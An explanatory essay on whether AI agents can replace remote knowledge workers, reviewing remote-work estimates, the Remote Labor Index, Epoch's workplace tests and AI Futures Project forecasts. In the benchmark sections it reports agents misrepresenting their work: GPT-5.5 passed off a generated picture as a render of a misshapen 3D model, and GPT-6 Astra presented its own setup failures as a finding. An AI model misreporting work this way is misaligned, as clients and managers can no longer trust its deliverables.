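# Replacing Remote Knowledge Workers with AI Agents, and Whether All-AI Companies Would Outcompete Human Ones

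## What remote knowledge work is and what replacing it would mean

Remote knowledge work is paid work whose inputs and outputs all pass through a computer, so the person doing it could be anywhere. Programmers, bookkeepers, translators and insurance claims handlers mostly do this kind of work, even if they do it in an office. Since the early 2020s, developers have been building AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little or no human direction. Some researchers and company leaders expect agents to take over remote knowledge work within a few years. Some of them also expect companies made up only of agents to outcompete companies staffed by people wherever the product is digital. Others think agents will change most office jobs but eliminate few, or that full replacement is decades away.

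The two camps often misunderstand each other because "AI can do this job" may mean either that a model writes a decent report on request or that the employer no longer needs the employee. How much is at stake also depends on what counts as remote work.

### How much work is remote

The usual starting point is a 2020 paper by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman, who wanted to know how many Americans could do their jobs from home during the pandemic. They used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of nearly 1,000 occupations, and excluded those where survey answers suggested the job required physical presence, for example because most respondents work outdoors every day or the average respondent uses email less than once a month. According to Matthew Barnett of the research institute Epoch AI, that left 37% of US jobs, which together paid about 46% of all wages, so the average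 remaining job pays about 45% more than the average excluded job.

The widely cited 37% estimate depends heavily on the cut-offs used to classify jobs. In *How many jobs can be done remotely?*, Wiebe (2025) reran the classification with the cut-offs moved by half a point on the five-point survey scale. The looser version classified 59% of jobs as remote and the stricter one 25%. Wiebe found no justification in the original paper for the cut-offs it used.

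Barnett's study bears more directly on automation. He had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label every task in the same database as remote or not, and checked a small sample by hand. GPT-4o labeled about 34% of tasks as remote, but because most jobs mix remote and non-remote tasks, only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labeled remote (18% if only the top three count). Barnett explains the gap with the earlier estimate by arguing that the pandemic lowered the standard for remote work. A doctor on a video call, for example, was doing the job from home, if imperfectly. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because his 13% is a share of occupations rather than workers.

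The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that in 2025 an average of 22.4% of Americans at work actually teleworked or worked at home for at least part of the survey week, and 10.5%, or 16.6 million people, did so for all their hours. In computer and mathematical occupations, 36.1% worked entirely from home, compared with 4.2% in education and 0.8% in construction. The Bureau's overall rate for March 2026 was nearly the same, at 22.6%.

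Telework is an imperfect measure of remote knowledge work. It excludes programmers who commute to an office, even though their work counts as remote knowledge work. It also includes the 7.2% of personal care workers who "telework" all their hours, presumably because many of them mind children in their own homes. Overall, remote knowledge work seems to make up between a tenth and a third of American jobs, and a larger share of wages. The share of jobs is probably in the lower half of that range if every duty must be done through a screen.

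### How an agent works through a computer

A language model by itself takes in text or images and produces text. To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in a program that runs a loop. The program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a file editor or an email account. The model writes a request to use one of the tools, and the program carries it out and returns the result. The model then uses the result to write its next request, and the loop continues until the model marks the task as finished or the budget runs out.

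Many tools are programs that the model can call directly, but much office software offers no such access, so the agent has to use the screen. In October 2024, the AI company Anthropic announced in *Developing a computer use model* that its model Claude could move a cursor, click in the right place and type on a virtual keyboard. Anthropic's current documentation, *Computer use tool*, lists 17 actions the model can take, including taking a screenshot, clicking, typing and zooming in. To approve an invoice, an agent might request a screenshot of the accounting program, find the right button, request a click there, and take a second screenshot to check that the payment went through.

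If a job is done entirely through a computer, an AI agent can in principle have the same access as the employee, without anyone having to build a robot. But calling a product an "agent" doesn't mean it can do the job alone. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, includes products that do most tasks independently but still rely on the user for critical decisions. On the autonomy scale that the Index borrows, this is a level where "user and agent collaboratively plan, delegate, and execute". An employer who wants to replace the worker entirely needs an agent with much more autonomy.

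### Task, project, job and firm

For an analyst at a retail company, cleaning up last month's sales spreadsheet is a task, a single piece of work. Delivering a finished report on why sales fell in one region is a project, a complete commissioned piece of work that the client accepts or sends back. The analyst's job is all the duties one employee holds. It includes writing reports, but also noticing when one is needed, getting figures from a reluctant colleague, warning the boss that the regional data are unreliable, and still being there in March to answer a question about a number from November. Running the company means choosing what to sell and at what price, raising money, signing contracts and taking responsibility for losses.

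Success at one of these levels is weak evidence of success at the next level up, partly because errors accumulate across tasks. If a project consists of 20 tasks, an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and errors are independent and never caught, the agent will finish the whole project without an error only 36% of the time (0.95^20). Real agents check and repair some of their work, so this is too pessimistic as a prediction, but it shows how an agent can score well on tasks but poorly on projects.

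Someone also has to define the work. The Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* warns that good results on tests made of self-contained tasks, which need little tacit or contextual knowledge, may not carry over to real settings. Tests of whole projects get closer. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page describes one in which agents attempt 240 real freelance assignments from start to finish, but somebody else has already written the brief for each assignment. Testing a whole job is harder still. A researcher at Epoch AI who wanted to see whether agents could take over the researcher's own position picked three tasks that staff had done. This is a sensible way to start, but it leaves out most of what happens between the tasks.

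Several writers who doubt rapid replacement base their case on this gap. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) predicts that AI will take over many tasks within jobs, but perhaps not the jobs themselves. O'Connor (2026) argues in *A meeting a day keeps the robots away* that predictions of imminent white-collar automation show how little people appreciate what other people's jobs entail. Owens (2026), in *Take the messy job*, reports on a book by three economists who think the messiest jobs, not the hardest, are most likely to survive. If the economists are right, an agent's record in difficult but tidy work, such as programming contests, is a poor guide to which employees it can replace.

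Replacement also differs from assistance, though the two are easy to confuse in employment figures. Assistance makes an employee more productive, but AI has replaced the employee only if the work continues without them. Assistance can still lead to job losses. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* cites a trial in which customer service workers with an AI assistant completed 14% more tasks. At that rate nine people can do the work of ten, and if demand stays flat the tenth may be laid off even though no machine can do that person's job. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, summarises the International AI Safety Report 2026 as concluding that agents, for now, complement people. That conclusion dates from early in the year, and agents have improved a lot since, but the distinction between assistance and replacement still holds.

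### The drop-in remote worker

The version of replacement that has most shaped the debate is the "drop-in remote worker", an AI agent that a company can hire, brief and manage like a remote employee without having to reorganize. The phrase comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. On 4 June 2024 he published "Situational Awareness", a book-length series of essays. The first essay, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, describes an agent that joins a company, goes through onboarding like a new hire, messages colleagues on Slack, uses the company's software and completes big projects alone, working for the equivalent of weeks.

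Aschenbrenner expected something like this by 2027, a date he got by extending trends. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms had been contributing a similar gain. Multiplied together, these make about tenfold a year, or about 10,000-fold over the four years after GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. His best guess was higher, about 100,000-fold by the end of 2027, which he considered as large a jump as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He roughly compared that earlier jump to going from a preschooler to a clever high-school student.

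More training alone would produce a cleverer chatbot. To get an agent that could work as a colleague, Aschenbrenner thought developers also had to remove three handicaps, a process he called "unhobbling":

- Models lacked context. GPT-4 resembled a smart new hire five minutes after arriving, who has read none of the company's documents and met none of the team.
- They could not work for long. A few hundred tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) correspond to a few minutes of human thought at 100 tokens a minute. Several months of work would take millions, and models went off the rails long before that.
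- They could not operate a computer as a person does.

Work on the last of these moved quickly. Within five months of the essay, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could move a cursor. *Situational Awareness* also lists ways the forecast could fail: developers might run out of training data, or the unhobbling might stop at "expert chatbots". Kannegieter (2024) replied in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the case for 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

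New technology normally spreads through workplaces slowly, because companies must redesign their routines to benefit from it. The Penn Wharton Budget Model found that 40 to 50% of workers were using earlier technologies, such as the personal computer and the internet, at the end of the first decade. Aschenbrenner expected half-capable AI to meet the same delay, since it would need "tons of schlep" (tedious integration work) before companies benefited. A "drop-in" worker would mostly avoid this delay, because companies already know how to take on a remote employee. They create an account, name a manager and send the first assignment. Aschenbrenner therefore expected a sudden jump in economic value, with capable agents arriving before companies had finished adapting to the weaker ones.

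This argument is good but incomplete, because whether an agent can be a drop-in replacement also depends on the company. A firm whose know-how is written down can onboard an agent far more easily than one where everybody asks the same long-serving colleague. Aschenbrenner also conceded that regulation or social choice could slow the rollout in fields like medicine and law, however good the agents were.

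### Where the definition gets difficult

An agent that does 95% of a job's tasks but not the rest is not a drop-in worker, though it could still replace most of an office's staff. If the remaining tasks take 5% of the working time and can be pooled, one person can cover them for 20 jobs. But if the remaining duty is to approve the agent's work and take responsibility for it, and doing so responsibly means spending another 15% of the time reading that work, one person can cover only five jobs. In both cases someone has to reorganise the old jobs into new ones, which a drop-in worker would make unnecessary.

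This may be the common case. The Penn Wharton Budget Model estimates that AI could do all the work in only about 1% of US jobs, but 90 to 99% of the work in more than a quarter of them. The ratings behind these numbers come from a 2024 paper and are weak evidence of what agents can do now. It is still instructive that far more jobs fall just short of complete automation than reach it.

An agent that can do every task but needs a new briefing each morning is harder to classify. If it can brief itself by rereading notes it keeps, its forgetfulness hardly matters. But if a manager must spend half an hour a day briefing each agent, 16 agents take up the manager's entire eight-hour day. Whether such an agent counts as a drop-in worker therefore depends on how much of the job's knowledge can be written down. It counts on a support desk with a good manual, but not in a job where the worker is valuable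 for having learned over ten years which clients exaggerate.

An agent that matches the average employee but not the best one passes this test, since companies hire average employees all the time. It would not replace everyone, because in jobs where the best people produce far more than the average, such as research or selling to large clients, an employer would keep those whose extra output is worth more than their extra cost. Predicting that AI will match the typical office worker by a certain date is therefore a weaker claim than predicting that it will match the top experts by then, and the first milestone may well come years earlier.

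### The claim in five premises

Even a perfect drop-in worker would not show that companies without people win. An ordinary company could hire the agents too and keep its staff. The full claim, from capable agents to victorious AI-only firms (companies in which agents do all the work, including management, though people may own them), needs five premises:

1. Agents can do the work of remote knowledge workers to the standard that employers expect.
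2. Agents cost less than people for the same work, once the employer has paid for supervision and for correcting mistakes.
3. Adding people to a team of agents no longer improves the result enough to justify their pay.
4. A firm made only of agents is better organised than one that combines agents with people.
5. The market rewards that advantage, so that customers, investors and regulators let AI-only firms grow at the expense of the others.

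AI agents that are capable and cost less than workers are enough to put many people out of work. But AI-only firms would need a further advantage to win, because an AI-using firm, which employs people and also gives much of its work to agents, can use the same agents at the same cost.

The whole claim comes true only when the last of its five premises does. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of holding by 2030, and treats them as independent, should give the whole claim about a 33% chance. The premises are surely not independent, since better agents would make several of them more likely at once. That makes the probability of the whole claim higher, but it can't exceed the probability of the least likely premise. Aschenbrenner's 2027 date is for the first premise.

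## How much paid remote work AI agents can complete

The Remote Labor Index, a test of 240 real freelance projects, is the most useful evidence for the first premise, that agents can do remote work to the standard employers expect. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, and Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, launched it in October 2025. At launch, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, reached 41.3%.

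This is a very fast rise. The meaning of the 41.3% figure depends on how the researchers chose the projects and graded the results. It isn't the share of remote work that AI can do, still less the share of remote workers an employer could do without.

### How the Remote Labor Index works

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace. They recruited 358 freelancers, who had completed an average of 89 jobs, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They narrowed 550 samples, plus some work they found elsewhere, to 240 projects in 23 categories. The largest categories include video and animation, 3D modeling, graphic design, audio, architecture and game development. One project requires five short animations of a new pair of earbuds, and another requires an interactive map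 of the World Happiness Report.

Each project includes a brief, the files needed for the job, and the finished work that a professional produced. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were huge, taking up to 450 hours or costing up to $22,500. Those averages work out to a little over $20 an hour, so the agents are competing with experienced freelancers but not with highly paid specialists.

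An agent receives the brief and the files and has to deliver finished work without further help. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Each evaluator rates the work as not as good and unacceptable, as good, or better, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the percentage of projects rated as good or better, so work that is nearly good enough gets no credit. The researchers had tried scoring against detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still look amateurish, so evaluators now judge the work as a whole.

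Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their grades were reliable because almost every project failed. Two people who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. Stronger evidence comes from the researchers' audits, in which they rechecked every deliverable that had passed. Two of the researchers also regraded 50 randomly chosen projects and found no case where an evaluator had wrongly failed the AI. The researchers expected agreement to drop as AI work improved and its flaws became harder to spot.

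### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The scores below come from the original paper, the Center for AI Safety's mid-2026 update (*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*), and Anthropic's launch page for the newest model, *Claude Fable 5.2*. The project counts are calculated from the percentages.

| Agent or model | Reported | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 | Mazeika and colleagues |
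| Claude Opus 4.6 | Before July 2026 | 4.2% | 10 | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 | Anthropic |
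| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 | Anthropic |

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and much of the press reported Fable 5's initial score of 16.1%. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 explained in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that US export controls had cut the test short after 218 of the 240 projects. If the model had failed all 22 missing projects, its score would have been 14.6%. The later figure of 15.8% suggests that it passed three of them.

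With only 240 projects, a score near 20% has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by a single project, which is too small a gap to be meaningful, but Fable 5.2's lead over both is far too large to be luck. Scores are changing so fast that published summaries can be out of date, and Epoch AI's page on the index still lists scores in the low single digits.

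Some of the improvement comes from the setup rather than the models. In 2025 the agents spent an average of $2.34 per project, and those using Scale AI's computer-use program had an hour by default. By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety was giving each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, where a project needed it, a powerful graphics processor. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Setup can make a large difference. For example, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects in one software environment and 0.8% in another. The source of the improvement wouldn't matter to an employer, but it matters for forecasts because an increase like the one from one hour to 24 is hard to repeat.

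Anthropic's launch page gives no budget for the November scores, doesn't say who the graders were, and refers to a separate technical report for the method. Small differences between the July and November scores therefore don't deserve much weight. But a change of method would not easily explain the big jump, because in Anthropic's own comparison, Fable 5.1 scored only two points above Fable 5's July score, while Fable 5.2 scored more than twice as high as Fable 5.1.

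The likeliest explanation for Fable 5.2's gain on the Remote Labor Index is that it got much better at visual and spatial work, which makes up a large part of the index. In the same comparison, it improved on its predecessor only from 61.5% to 66.1% on AA-Briefcase, a test of general knowledge work, but from 44.8% to 73.4% on reading charts and from 27.6% to 64.9% on controlling a simulated robot. Anthropic also describes it as the company's best model for designing 3D objects, animations and videos. Better vision can't be the only cause, since GPT-6 Astra reads charts almost as accurately (71.0%) and completed half as many projects. Still, the gain doesn't show that agents became twice as useful to an accounting firm in the autumn of 2026.

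### How a project fails

In one project, a client has an engagement ring with an emerald-cut (rectangular) center stone and wants to see it with a marquise cut, an oval with pointed ends. The agent gets a reference photo and a table of specifications, and must model the ring in 3D with the new stone and deliver photorealistic images of it in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring looked far better than earlier models' attempts. The project still failed because, up close, the prongs (the small claws that hold the stone) had a crude rounded shape that the Center for AI Safety considered unprofessional.

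GPT-5.5 failed an architecture project in a more worrying way. The client had supplied a scanned floor plan, photos and measurements, and wanted a clean plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was a misshapen block without textures. A client who opened only the picture would not have noticed the problem until the builder needed the model.

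The failures of 2025 were much cruder. Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, and corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%. Some deliverables had more than one of these problems. One agent submitted eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The projects that agents completed were also small. Manus passed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money, $1,720 out of a possible $143,991.

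AI agents' typical errors used to be obvious to anyone, but now they take some expertise to find. After using Fable 5.2 before its public launch, Mollick (2026) similarly wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its weak spots are no longer mainly simple mistakes and invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. The change is an improvement, but it makes the work harder to check.

### Agents that check other agents

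Worker agents tend to rate their own output too highly and submit it too early, so the most useful addition to the 2026 setup was an independent "critic" agent. The Center for AI Safety had the critic open the files, take screenshots and compare the result with the brief, as a demanding client would. The worker then revised the deliverable, and the two repeated the cycle until the critic had no more objections or the budget ran out. This improved results and let the agents use a larger budget to produce better work.

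Human evaluators are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also tested whether an agent could replace them. It built an automated judge that opened the AI's and the human's deliverables in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers tuned the judge's threshold on four earlier models until it passed about 3% of their deliverables, close to the human evaluators' 3.3%. On two newer models, the judge's pass rates were more than double those of the human evaluators: 17.9% versus 6.3% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% versus 8.3% for Opus 4.8. It still ranked the models almost correctly.

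The Center for AI Safety says this is because judging such work is itself a hard computer task. A judge has to open the 3D project and look at the geometry to catch the fake bathroom, and an agent that operates the software badly won't do that. The tuning probably also contributed. A threshold that separates good work from eight-second videos and corrupted files may be useless for catching flawed work that looks good until someone examines the prongs.

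The critic presumably has the same blind spots as the judge, so the loop can remove only flaws that an agent can find. A company without people would also need a way to tell whether work is good enough to send to the customer. Agents may get better at judging work as their computer skills improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software, at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for the company's previous model. A judge built on a current model might therefore do better than the one the Center for AI Safety tested, but it would have to improve at least as fast as the flaws in the work become subtler.

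### Why longer projects are not harder for AI

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, uses a different measure, the time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then let a model attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. If h is eight hours and β is 1, the model completes half of the tasks that take a person a full working day, but it reaches an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person two hours or less. The model itself may finish these tasks in minutes.

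Many forecasts of when AI will take over office work extrapolate the growth of models' time horizons, meaning the length of task they can complete 50% of the time. The Center for AI Safety had the working times needed to calculate time horizons for the Remote Labor Index, but found that the method doesn't work there because success rates did not fall as projects got longer. If anything, they rose slightly. When a model completes about 16% of projects whether they are short or long, the curve of success rate against project length doesn't cross 50% at any meaningful length.

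This is because freelance projects vary more in the type of work than in length. Current models can't reliably transcribe a piece of music or play-test a real-time game, even when a professional could do so quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours. In software, a longer task is often more of the same work with more chances to go wrong, so the time horizon is a sensible measure there. Agents have completed so few freelance projects that the pattern could still change as models improve. For now, forecasters can't infer from a one-month time horizon in programming that agents will be able to do a month of an architect's or a video editor's work.

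### Higher scores on shorter tasks

AI models do much better on OpenAI's GDPval, which came out shortly before the Remote Labor Index. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to US GDP, such as finance, health care and government. A typical task is to produce a report, presentation or spreadsheet from supplied materials. Professionals from the same occupation compare the model's version with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues described models as already near parity with people on GDPval, while the best agent that month passed 2.5% of the projects in their own Remote Labor Index.

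The two results are consistent because they measure different kinds of work. GDPval tasks are mostly reading, research and writing, which language models do best. The freelance projects take more than twice as long as GDPval tasks on average and often require producing a video, a game or a 3D model. Mazeika and colleagues interpret GDPval as evidence that AI can help people in many occupations, but not that it can complete a project from start to finish.

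*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticizes GDPval for choosing occupations by their share of the economy, since many ordinary tasks can't justify the price of the best models. Its own benchmark covers fields where better answers are worth a lot, such as chip design, quantitative trading and cybersecurity. This is sensible for tracking the most capable models, but GDPval's choice is better for judging whether AI can replace office workers in general, because most of them don't work in such specialized fields.

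Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, three tests of professional work. They expect AI to become more useful as scores on all three rise. But the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, so even very high scores would not show that AI can automate an entire profession.

### An employer's own standard

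Researchers at Epoch AI came closer to testing agents on a real job by using Epoch's own work. In an earlier test there, agents had failed all three tasks. In October 2026, the researchers gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). They graded the results against the criteria they would apply to a human employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

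A 65% score doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may be meeting the easier criteria. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too small a text budget, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A research manager who had to discover this mistake alone might have been better off without the report. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while the human designer had made a simple one.

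The newer models did better, but when Hong (2026) tested six models in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of general capability. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, the same weakness that made a critic and human judges necessary in the freelance test. Two Claude models did match an outside contractor at analyzing a data center.

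### How all of these results can be true

Fable 5.2 passed 41.3% of the freelance projects and none of the tasks at Epoch, partly because the two tests use different standards. Evaluators of the freelance projects compare the AI's work with a freelancer's $200 deliverable and excuse minor flaws that both share. At Epoch, the AI's work has to meet the standard that a specialized research institute sets for its own staff.

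Scoring also matters, because an agent can have an average score of 82% without fully completing any task. For example, if a task has 20 criteria and an agent has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all 20 in about 2% of attempts. The number 20 is only illustrative, and real criteria are not independent.

Both groups of researchers also removed work that AI could already do. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks makes it unsurprising that AI fails all the ones that remain. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories on the grounds that AI could already complete many of those projects. If they had included writing in proportion to its share of freelance work, the first score would surely have been higher than 2.5%.

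The index also leaves out difficult work. It has no projects from customer service, project management, recruiting or coaching, because these involve dealing with clients or colleagues, and none from search engine optimization, because nobody can tell immediately whether the work succeeded. Since the researchers excluded both easy and difficult work, nobody can convert 41.3% into a percentage of the remote economy, and it isn't clear whether the true number would be higher or lower.

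Epoch's result also rests on very few tasks. If an agent fails all 11 tasks, its true success rate on similar work could still be as high as 24% (at the usual 95% confidence level). The freelance result is more precise, but the Epoch result is closer to what an employer needs to know. Together, they support the first premise for a large minority of clearly specified projects, but not yet for whole jobs. The conclusion about whole jobs could soon be out of date because models are improving quickly. Fable 5.2 completed nearly twice as many freelance projects as the next-best model in Anthropic's comparison, and more than twice as many as its predecessor.

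### What a project leaves out

Each project in the Remote Labor Index begins with a complete brief. The researchers checked that the agent would need no outside information, and their standard instructions in 2025 told it not to ask any questions. The ban on questions puts the AI at a disadvantage, since a freelancer who is unsure about a color can message the client. But the complete brief helps the AI more, because much of the skill in office work is working out what the boss means by a vague request, or noticing that the boss has asked for the wrong thing.

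The test also leaves out colleagues, because the researchers chose work that one person can do alone so that it could be graded. *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a newer test that is closer to office work. In it, 18 models worked through simulated nine-hour days in which their responsibilities changed and they had to follow company rules without constant direction. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%. If one day's result doesn't affect the next, an agent that completes 69.6% of its days would get through a five-day week without a failed day about 16% of the time. How much this matters depends on the kind of failure. People routinely miss an email, but breaking a rule about customer data could cost a company more than the agent saved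 all year.

No project in these tests requires learning over months. Each one starts from nothing, and the longest run in the July 2026 freelance tests was 24 hours. The human freelancers also started with little context, because many work for clients they have never met. An employee who has made 50 charts for the same team knows which colors the director dislikes and which data source broke last spring. Such knowledge may be one reason two models could match Epoch's contractor on a task but not its staff.

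Responsibility is the hardest part to test. A company could have an agent attempt everything, then have people check the results and redo only what fails. Checking would probably take longer than in the freelance test, where evaluators needed an average of 11.4 minutes to grade a deliverable, against a median of 11.5 hours to produce one. The evaluators could compare each deliverable with a professional's finished version and stop at the first fatal flaw, whereas a manager would have no such version. When more than half of the deliverables are unacceptable and the agent submits them all as finished, someone competent has to examine every one, and the company has to explain to the client any error that person misses, such as the fake bathroom.

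## Forecasts drawn from trends in AI progress, and how they have moved

By late 2026, no test had shown an agent taking over a whole remote job, but agents were improving quickly, and several forecasters have used that rate of improvement to estimate when one will. The best-documented estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that includes Eli Lifland and former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. In December 2025 the group moved its estimated dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier three times. In November 2026 its forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

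The December 2025 and November 2026 revisions both depended heavily on how much AI already speeds up AI research, which outsiders can barely observe.

### Turning a trend into a date

A forecaster who extrapolates a trend first picks a measure of ability, such as the length of task a model can complete (its time horizon). The next steps are to estimate how long the measure takes to double, decide what level would amount to replacing a worker, and count the doublings in between:

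months until replacement = d × log₂(H / h)

Here h is today's time horizon, H is the required one, and d is the doubling time in months. Suppose the best model's time horizon is eight hours, and a forecaster thinks a company could do without its programmers once the horizon reaches a working year, or about 2,000 hours. That is 250 times as long, or about eight doublings. At four months per doubling, the horizon would reach a working year in 32 months. The table shows how the wait changes with the other two choices.

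| Required time horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Every 5.5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 4.4 | 18 months | 24 months | 31 months |
| One working year | 8.0 | 32 months | 44 months | 56 months |
| Three working years | 9.6 | 38 months | 53 months | 67 months |

The starting point matters much less. If the best model's horizon were really 16 hours, every date in the table would be only one doubling time earlier.

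Forecasters disagree about both choices. In August 2025, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A line fitted to the whole history will therefore give a later date than one fitted to the last two years.

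The required level is even harder to estimate. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo thought that AI would need a time horizon of about three years to automate coding at a leading AI company. Lifland's figure was 125 years, as the AI Futures Project confirmed in an exchange with readers. A figure longer than any career makes some sense as an allowance for test tasks being much tidier than real work. The two figures are 5.4 doublings apart, or about two and a half years if each doubling takes 5.5 months.

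The doubling time may also shrink as the horizon grows. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, eight doublings take about 23 months instead of 32, and infinitely many take only 40. Kokotajlo expects something like this, because an AI that can do anything a person can do, however long it takes the person, has an infinite time horizon. A physicist among the group's readers objected that a programmer does perhaps ten years of actual programming in a career, so an AI could outperform every programmer with a finite horizon and an ordinary exponential trend. Kokotajlo conceded that this view was reasonable. The two views can give much the same date, since lowering the required horizon has a similar effect to speeding up the trend.

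Finally, the forecaster has to allow for AI speeding up AI research. If AI makes research 1.5 times as fast as in the period used to fit the trend, the 32 months in the example become 21. If the speed-up grows with each new model, the wait is even shorter.

### Why AI 2027 was not a forecast of 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of AI development up to the end of 2027. In it, AI takes over all coding at a leading company, then all AI research, and becomes superintelligent (far better than the best people at nearly everything) before the year is over. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later, at 2028 for Kokotajlo and the early 2030s for Lifland, so the title can be mistaken for their central estimate. Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers might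 think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

The mode usually comes before the median in such forecasts because an invention can't arrive before today but could arrive decades from now. A forecaster in 2025 might have given a 10% chance to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spread the remaining 45% over all later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative chance first passes 50%. Lifland's August 2026 forecast for full coding automation was skewed in the same way, with a 10% chance by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070.

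The group's forecast did move later, but comparing its old mode, 2027, with its later medians, around 2030, exaggerates the change. Press reports often took the year in the title as the prediction, understandably, since the scenario puts specific events in specific months. The later medians therefore looked like a collapse of the original forecast. One reader told the group that they saw a four-year delay, from 2027 to 2031, and trusted the group somewhat less because of it. In November 2025 the group added a note to the scenario explaining the difference between the mode and the median.

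### Four revisions in a year

The group's later forecasts use three milestones. An Automated Coder (AC) is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is good enough that the company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A TED-AI could do any remote job, so it more than satisfies the first premise of the replacement claim, but an AC need not do anything outside software.

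| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Human-level AI or beyond | Median 2028 | Median early 2030s | First forecast |
| December 2025 | AC | Median late 2029 | Median early 2032 | Forecasting model |
| April 2026 | AC | Median mid-2028 | Median mid-2030 | Data and judgement |
| August 2026 | AC | Median November 2027 | Median January 2030 | Method |
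| November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | Data and judgement |

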